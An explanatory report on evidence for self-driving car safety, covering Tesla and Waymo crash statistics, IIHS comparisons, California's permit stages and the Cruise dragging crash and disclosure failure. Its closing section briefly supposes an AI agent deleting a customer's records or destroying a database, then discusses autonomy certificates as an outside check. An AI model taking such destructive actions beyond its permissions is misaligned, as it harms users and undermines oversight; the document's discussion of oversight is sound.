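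One injury when nine were expected would still be a good result. But nine is high compared with RAND's national figure for 2013, which would give about 2.4 reported injuries in 3.1 million miles, though city streets may well justify a higher number. At the national rate, even a record of no injuries would have a 9% chance of occurring by luck.

People were also still involved in the service after the monitors left. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January, in which a remote worker was driving the car. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Estimates of how well the software drives should list these crashes separately, along with how often the cars needed a remote driver.

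The Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in Austin on 3 September. It had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That total mixes driverless service with tests that had a driver. Four crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and the two with reported injuries happened in the faster tests, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

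### Investigations and withheld details

NHTSA has investigated failures that Tesla's collision rates can't explain. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article republished by 新浪汽车 as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Most of the reports involved no crash, so a collision count would miss them. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many drivers corrected similar mistakes without reporting them.

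NHTSA is scrutinizing the robotaxis separately. On the day the Cybercab entered service, the agency began auditing how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards (NHTSA, 2026). In October it began evaluating a petition alleging, with three videos as evidence, that robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the petition justifies a full investigation.

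Outsiders have had trouble checking Tesla's figures. NHTSA's crash database contains no mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that volunteers its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Tesla's crash rates therefore depend on mileage totals the company chooses to announce. In early 2026, Tesla was also withholding its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as "confidential business information", Fortune (2026) reported. Descriptions of at least some of these crashes are now public, including the one in Dallas.

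Federal records on Tesla's supervised systems were still redacted in November, when *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on the latest filings. Tesla had reported a record 236 crashes involving driver assistance for July, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Rising use would push that number up even if the software were improving. Full crash descriptions might show whether each driver had tried to intervene, which would help researchers study the failures that drivers miss.

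On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it was unclear whether the mileage total included supervised trips or earlier testing. If it did, a crash rate based on that total would again mix supervised and driverless miles.

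Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars. In October the company promised them unsupervised driving "next year", according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). The robotaxi results are better evidence for unsupervised driving than the supervised miles are, but they come from selected cities, between 6 a.m. and midnight, with remote workers who can drive a stuck car. They don't cover other trips a customer might want to make, such as crossing a mountain pass in snow at 3 a.m.

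## Waymo's driverless crash record

Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel to catch mistakes, so their crash record avoids the main problem with Tesla's supervised miles. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which Waymo calls "rider-only" miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

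### From safety drivers to empty cars

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited basis, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It still uses safety drivers when it tests somewhere new. Vital City noted that in New York, eight cars with trained specialists at the wheel drove from August 2025 to March 2026 with no reported collisions. The city has not renewed the permits.

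Before releasing new software or vehicles for driverless use, Waymo prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks whether the evidence meets them. The evidence covers the design of the vehicle, how the software drives and how the company runs the service.

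Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard, a higher standard than the average motorist.

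Waymo chose its own criteria, so crash data from real roads are an important check on them, but those data came late. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million rider-only miles, or three crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been between about 0.09 and 1.2 per million miles. By the time of that report, Waymo was already driving without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it must have relied mainly on other evidence when deciding to do so.

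### The figures through June 2026

Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure injuries well. The crash counts in this table are approximate because they come from the company's rounded figures.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
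| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |

The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, but it is hard to explain as luck. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about nine crashes, which would still be about 85% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

The count of three could also be slightly low because Waymo requests the police report only when its own first report to NHTSA listed the worst injury as serious or fatal. The count would miss a crash that Waymo called "moderate" but the police called serious, or one whose police report hadn't arrived. If it had missed three, the reduction would still be about 90%.

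The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of their injury crashes of all types, against 169 expected. In many of these, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

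In 2025, Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviews Waymo's crash reports, looked at 45 of the company's most serious recent crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It classes a crash as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside the Waymo alleges an injury, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which its car made no contact or was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

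For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A single company's fleet is like one of those drivers, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

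Waymo next corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without the correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may be wrong for particular cities. But the airbag figures also show an 82% reduction without any such correction, so the correction can't account for most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

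Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the fair comparison is with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have if they also drove 70% of their miles there.

This adjustment usually makes human drivers look worse in places where a taxi service concentrates on busy districts, but it seems necessary. It doesn't account for some factors, such as time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo has no local mileage data by time of day. The comparison also includes almost no driving in snow.

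The human benchmark covers only surface streets because Waymo's cars had driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The 82% reduction therefore does not show how its cars perform on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for freeways that Waymo could use later.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Tesla's advantage shrank sharply when Koopman compared its cars with newer ones, but Waymo's doesn't seem to shrink much. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

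Waymo's cars also sometimes drive with nobody inside to be hurt, which probably lowers the injury rate a little. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

The mix of software versions is a harder problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said Waymo's constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools every version because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare. The pooled data are good evidence about the driverless service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the newest software version.

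Waymo's own staff did most of this analysis, though anyone can download the underlying crash list. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI said he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash data, but he thought the results would be more credible if they came from someone other than Waymo.

### The insurance institute's study

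In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger published an outside comparison for IIHS, *Rise of the machines*. They used the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, but chose a different outcome, aiming to count the crashes that human drivers would normally report to the police.

The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then dropped about a quarter of the remaining incidents because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or the incident didn't amount to a crash. That left 736 crashes across all companies.

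They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They assumed yes if an airbag had fired, and no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. About 22% of the crashes qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

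This agreement is reassuring because IIHS sorted the crashes by its own method and has no stake in Waymo. But the two analyses aren't fully independent, since both start from the crash descriptions and mileage that Waymo supplies. The IIHS figure also depends on the researchers' guesses about when people call the police.

The city results agree much less well:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
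|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

Austin's 4% means little because Waymo had only just started there and the sample was small. San Francisco is more interesting because it is Waymo's best city for injury crashes in the company's own analysis but was one of its two worst in the institute's.

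### What changes the San Francisco figure

Part of the difference comes from the choice of outcome. IIHS counted crashes that damaged property without hurting anyone. A dense city probably produces many of these slow collisions, and a Waymo that avoids serious crashes may still be in minor ones. The reduction also varies by outcome in Waymo's own San Francisco data, at 94% for serious injuries, 90% for any injury and 84% for airbag deployments.

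The size of the reduction also depends on the benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90% below the company's benchmark of 6.71 for human drivers on the parts of the city's streets where its cars go. The same rate would be 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark and 66% below the Phoenix one.

A poorly chosen benchmark could hide most of Waymo's advantage. Waymo's rate of 0.67 looks only slightly better than average driving when compared with RAND's national figure for 2013, which was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. However, RAND's figure counts injured people instead of vehicles in crashes, and it includes freeways and quiet country roads.

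The correction for unreported injuries explains little of the gap in San Francisco. Without it, Waymo's reduction there would still be about 85%. The two studies also cover different years, so the cars may have improved. If San Franciscans call the police about minor crashes less often than the IIHS study assumes, its 35% estimate is too low. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

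Someone deciding whether to allow Waymo's driverless cars should probably give more weight to injuries than to minor damage. But "90% safer in San Francisco" is a poor summary because it leaves out the 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes.

### The institute's warning about federal data

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo's cars, because no other company had published its mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

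Teoh and colleagues read every crash description from 50 million miles of driving by hand. This took a lot of work, and they call the method unsustainable. Waymo has since driven more than five times as far.

In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one up-to-date record for each crash, an end to the redaction of whole crash descriptions, and a note of the automation level in use just before impact. The mileage rule would probably help most, because without it outsiders couldn't calculate another robotaxi company's crash rate, even if it were much worse than Waymo's.

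Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By November 2026, the company ran driverless rides in 15 areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some of the other ten may have opened after June, but the comparison leaves out the places where the cars have the least experience.

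### Deaths and the 275-million-mile threshold

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are 3.7 million short of RAND's threshold of 275 million miles without a death, and its cars have probably driven that distance since June.

Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver in a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that the impact killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The Argument describes a second crash, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a different car then hit and killed the motorcyclist.

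Waymo's software does not appear to have done anything wrong in either fatal crash. The deaths still disqualify its record from RAND's failure-free test. The human death rate in that test includes people hit while waiting at red lights, so excluding such deaths only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair.

One alternative is to compare how often human drivers and Waymo's vehicles are in fatal crashes. The Argument puts the human rate at one fatal crash per 56 million miles, or about five over Waymo's distance. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so Waymo can't have had more than about three fatal crashes among those it counted. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 29% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

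Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The motorcycle crash involved three vehicles and the San Francisco crash seven, so he assigned Waymo 0.33 and 0.14 of a death, or 0.47 in all. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total is far lower, but one more death in a single-car crash would triple it.

These difficulties led to a dispute over whether robotaxis are known to be safer than human drivers. David Zipper wrote in Bloomberg that we still don't know, partly because of the deaths. An article in The Argument replied that he had miscalculated the human death rate and that deaths are too rare to be a sensible measure. Waymo agrees that deaths are rare and publishes no separate comparison for them.

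The Argument is right that injuries are better evidence for now. Waymo's crashes also seem less severe so far. About 1 in 60 of its injury crashes was serious, compared with about 1 in 18 in the human benchmark. But The Argument's claim is about Waymo and should not be extended to every robotaxi.

### The New York dispute

Small numbers also complicated a comparison with New York drivers. In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's Uber and Lyft drivers. They concluded that Waymo's cars had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of the city's for-hire fleet (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

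The comparison used three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire crashes. With counts this small, the true ratio could have been anywhere from below 0.5 to about 5, even if all the data had been right. Miller pointed out that one of the three Waymo crashes was the one at the red light. Removing it would lower the ratio to about 1, but the researchers would then also have had to remove for-hire crashes in which the driver was blameless.

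Nessen also reported that Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet. Waymo questioned the researchers' definition of a serious injury and warned against applying its record in one place to another, though it hoped its cars would make New York safer too.

The researchers soon retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data. The current page for Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* describes Waymo's preliminary record as "encouraging" and calls for more miles of driving in more conditions.

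The retraction doesn't settle whether Waymo is safer than a professional driver. Robotaxis mostly replace taxis and Ubers, as Vital City noted, so professional drivers are a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to license them. Waymo knows of no public data good enough to make that comparison across a range of outcomes. New York could collect such data before it allows driverless cars.

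### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. School officials in Austin reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five happened after Waymo wrote that it had updated its software to fix the problem, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

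None of this would affect Waymo's injury figures unless a car hit a child. Waymo counts the crash if another driver hits a car stalled in a traffic lane, but it doesn't count a stall that only blocks a fire engine. California's new reports on immobilised cars should help track such stalls.

Waymo's cars showed a bigger weakness on freeways. The company began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025, then suspended freeway trips nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. One passenger wrote that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) quoted the company's reply that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

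That number is large, but it doesn't distinguish a closed freeway from a few cones beside a city street. In June, Waymo issued the fleet's sixth recall, covering about 4,000 cars, after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Freeway rides began gradually returning in late July.

The fix didn't last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

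California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo noted that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". The lack of collisions is only weakly reassuring, because road workers don't expect a car to come through a closed lane and might have no time to move. Three cars entered the same closure, which looks more like one shared mistake than three isolated ones.

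The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's good crash record, which comes from city streets. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week there, Sataua reported. On freeways, Waymo has gone back to testing with specialists at the wheel.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers with information or advice. The car still does the driving, so it counts as Level 4.

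A driverless car can also fail because a remote worker makes a mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

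Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practice. But the company's safety page doesn't give the number of requests per mile or the share that workers answer wrongly.

Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, when Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, on average, in complex urban environments. On a 20-minute ride, that would be 24 to 48 seconds. Waymo's rate could be quite different, so Cruise's figure is only an indication of how much human help a driverless service might use.

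Waymo's remote workers affect its crash record much less than Tesla's drivers affect Tesla's. A remote worker in Michigan can't grab the wheel when a car in Austin swerves, so most sudden failures should appear in the record. The record can miss slower failures, because if the car stops in front of something confusing and a worker gives the right answer, the data won't include the mistake the software might have made alone.

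Waymo's crash figures therefore reflect both its cars and the people who support them. They are good evidence of how safe the service will be next month, provided the support stays the same. If Waymo gave each worker twice as many cars, the workers might respond more slowly or less carefully, and the old crash rate would predict future crashes less reliably.

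## California's permit stages and the suspension of Cruise

California regulates the move from supervised to driverless cars in stages. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and a third for deployment, which includes commercial service. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had obtained all three. In October 2023, the state suspended its two driverless permits, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

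### The three permits

California introduced rules for testing with a safety driver in 2014 and for driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's proposal, *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. Under the old rules, a company could apply for deployment without having held a testing permit, Mondaq noted. The rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to go through the stages in order, and they also ended disengagement reports.

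| Permit | Test miles needed first, light vehicles | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

Companies may not charge passengers during testing. A robotaxi company with a deployment permit must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services.

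The test miles must cover the whole operating domain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a deployment permit must apply again before making any of seven changes, such as adding an area or type of road, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For a light vehicle, the new application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

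New driving software is not one of the seven changes, so a company can install it without a new application as long as the permit's other terms stay the same. The company must apply, however, to run its cars for an extra hour at night. Exempting software is practical because companies update it often and the DMV wants them to fix safety problems quickly. It also means that a company can keep a permit it earned with software its cars no longer use.

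### What 50,000 miles can show

Serious crashes are so rare that 50,000 miles of driving provides little evidence about them. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have over that distance. The first rate, from a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, is the human benchmark Cruise used. The next two are Waymo's benchmarks, and the last is RAND's national death rate for 2013.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 50,000 miles | Chance of none in 50,000 miles |
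|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 0.59 | 56% |
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Death | 0.0109 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human benchmark. In the first stage, the safety driver may also have prevented some crashes.

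The DMV doesn't require those miles to be free of crashes. A company applying for driverless deployment must submit its crash reports, hard-braking events and immobilisations from the previous year, but the rules set no maximum for any of them. The mileage requirement keeps out companies that have barely driven in the city where they want to operate, and it gives engineers a chance to find common faults, but evidence that the cars are safe has to come mainly from other sources.

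### The safety case

That evidence belongs in the safety case, which companies must now describe at every stage. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to show that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The company has to cover:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken
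- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks specific to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which concerns how the company runs its cars

The DMV also lists 14 elements, and the description must include each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Some concern the vehicle, such as how its automated system fits with the original car and how the company tests it. Others concern the organisation. For driverless cars, the company must give the average and maximum delay on the connection between a car and its remote assistants. It must also explain how it will investigate incidents and share information about them with outsiders, including the DMV where appropriate.

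A company has to describe its evidence but doesn't have to submit all of it, because the California DMV reasoned that the full evidence could be very technical and long. The DMV also chose not to require a single safety standard, since several recognised approaches exist. It can bring in outside experts to review a case.

SFCTA (2024) welcomed the safety case in an earlier draft of the rules but wanted the DMV to set basic standards for acceptable safety on public roads and make companies state whether they could meet them. The final rules still don't define "unreasonable risk", and the law firm Covington notes that they give the DMV substantial discretion over permits. A new fleet couldn't drive far enough to show that it met a numerical standard for deaths, but the DMV could set one for injury crashes and apply it as the fleet grows. Without such a standard, two reviewers could accept the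 same facts and still disagree about whether to grant the permit.

### Restricting a permit

A deployment permit has no expiry date, so it matters what the DMV can do after granting one. Under the 2026 rules, the department can limit the number of cars, the area or types of road they use, or their hours of operation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on speed and weather. The DMV can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and the company must show how it has addressed the problem before the DMV lifts them.

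The department can also require a test driver or support worker in the car, which in effect returns a driverless service to an earlier stage. These powers let regulators respond to a specific weakness without shutting down a whole service. For example, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, as Potter reported, but the cars could keep driving on city streets.

### How Cruise reached the top

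Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and had completed a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in the city. That is 20 times the driverless mileage the 2026 rules require. Cruise compared its record with human ride-hail drivers' record in similar conditions and called the results "compelling evidence" that driverless cars were already making roads safer. It later revised the figures in its *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, which used 5.6 million miles of human driving.

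| Type of collision | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 54% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Collisions to which the Cruise car contributed most | 92% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Collisions with a meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer |

The last row implies that Cruise's cars had about three such collisions in a million miles, compared with about 12 for the human drivers. Because three is a small count, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 25% to 95%, even if the human rate was exactly right. Cruise's cars probably did have fewer of these collisions than ride-hail drivers, but Cruise itself decided which collisions carried a meaningful risk of injury and which car had contributed most.

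Outsiders had little chance to check Cruise's safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) later found 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that people would probably have reported to the police, but it lacked the mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in the first million miles. Five involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, and the Cruise car was stationary in all five. The record therefore included no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a pedestrian, and no evidence of what the car would do after hitting one.

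In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and expand the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) noted that Cruise's full access to the city had lasted only two months.

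### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

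Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. After the Cruise car hit her, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A mapping error contributed, as the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

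In this case, pulling over put the woman at risk of further injury. The manoeuvre is usually a sensible response to a collision, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another one.

Cruise's remote staff could assist its cars, but they did not prevent the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening.

### What regulators saw

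Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, then asked for the remaining footage and received it on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, interviewed 88 employees and contractors. It found that Cruise had played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging in its meetings with officials. Poor internet connections had probably stopped officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly and fully. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it to the officials. When Cruise published the findings, it acknowledged that it had decided to let the "video speak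 for itself".

Both accounts could be true if the video froze or cut out. They agree on the main point, that Cruise knew its car had dragged someone and didn't say so. Cruise could have disclosed this in one sentence, even if the connection was bad.

Cruise also misinformed the public. Its staff did not yet know about the dragging when it issued its first press statement. After they found out, the company left the statement unchanged and kept sharing incomplete footage, because its leaders were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the crash.

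Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. It described Cruise's approach to disclosure as "passive, nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The firm did not find evidence establishing that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise had commissioned the review, although the firm also criticized the company's management harshly.

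### The suspension and the end of the service

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the car's behaviour after the crash suggested Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise could still have tested at the lowest permit stage.

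Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide, including trips with safety drivers. In November it recalled its software to correct how its cars responded to collisions. Vogt resigned as chief executive, and nine other people, including senior managers, left in December.

The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. The CPUC imposed a $112,500 penalty in 2024, after Cruise offered to settle. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million that September because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission makes the company's failure look worse than it does in Quinn Emanuel's account of the October meetings, which put much of the blame on bad internet connections and poor judgment.

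General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's technical work into driver assistance. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

### Two separate failures

The first failure was a rare event that had not appeared in Cruise's record. If a Cruise car met a situation like this once every 5 million miles on average, it would have had an 82% chance of driving its first million miles without one. The 2026 mileage minimum would not have helped, since Cruise had already driven much further than that.

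Crash rates have another weakness here, because a count of injury crashes would record one crash whether the car stayed still or dragged the woman. Engineers could have found the fault by simulating a person trapped under the car, but only if someone had thought to test for it. In the new safety case, companies explain how their tests address dangerous situations they have not yet identified. This can prompt engineers to look for such situations, although nobody can show that they have found them all.

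Cruise's second failure was incomplete reporting. More test miles would not have fixed this, because regulators can't judge a record if the company leaves out the worst part. The omission also cast doubt on Cruise's earlier safety claims, which outsiders had been unable to check.

Quinn Emanuel's description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound" may be too simple, because the DMV also found the vehicles unsafe and might have suspended Cruise for that reason alone. But Cruise would have been in a much stronger position to argue for a narrower response if it had explained the dragging on 3 October.

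The 2026 rules require companies to give the DMV their full federal crash reports, and they let the department suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules still set no similar minimum for the time afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The DMV can ask for additional video, but it would first have to know that something relevant happened after the collision.

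### Outside checks on AI agents

People seldom need outside approval to give an AI agent wider permissions. If the agent then deletes a customer's records, there is often no public agency that must be told or that can order the user to restore the old limits. Users can usually reduce an agent's permissions much faster than the DMV can restrict a permit, but they need to know they have a reason to. A company whose agent has worked well for months may never learn that the same agent destroyed a database elsewhere.

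Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates issued by an outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests. A change of model would require renewing the certificate, though renewal could be faster after a minor update. California, by contrast, lets a company replace its driving software without a new permit.

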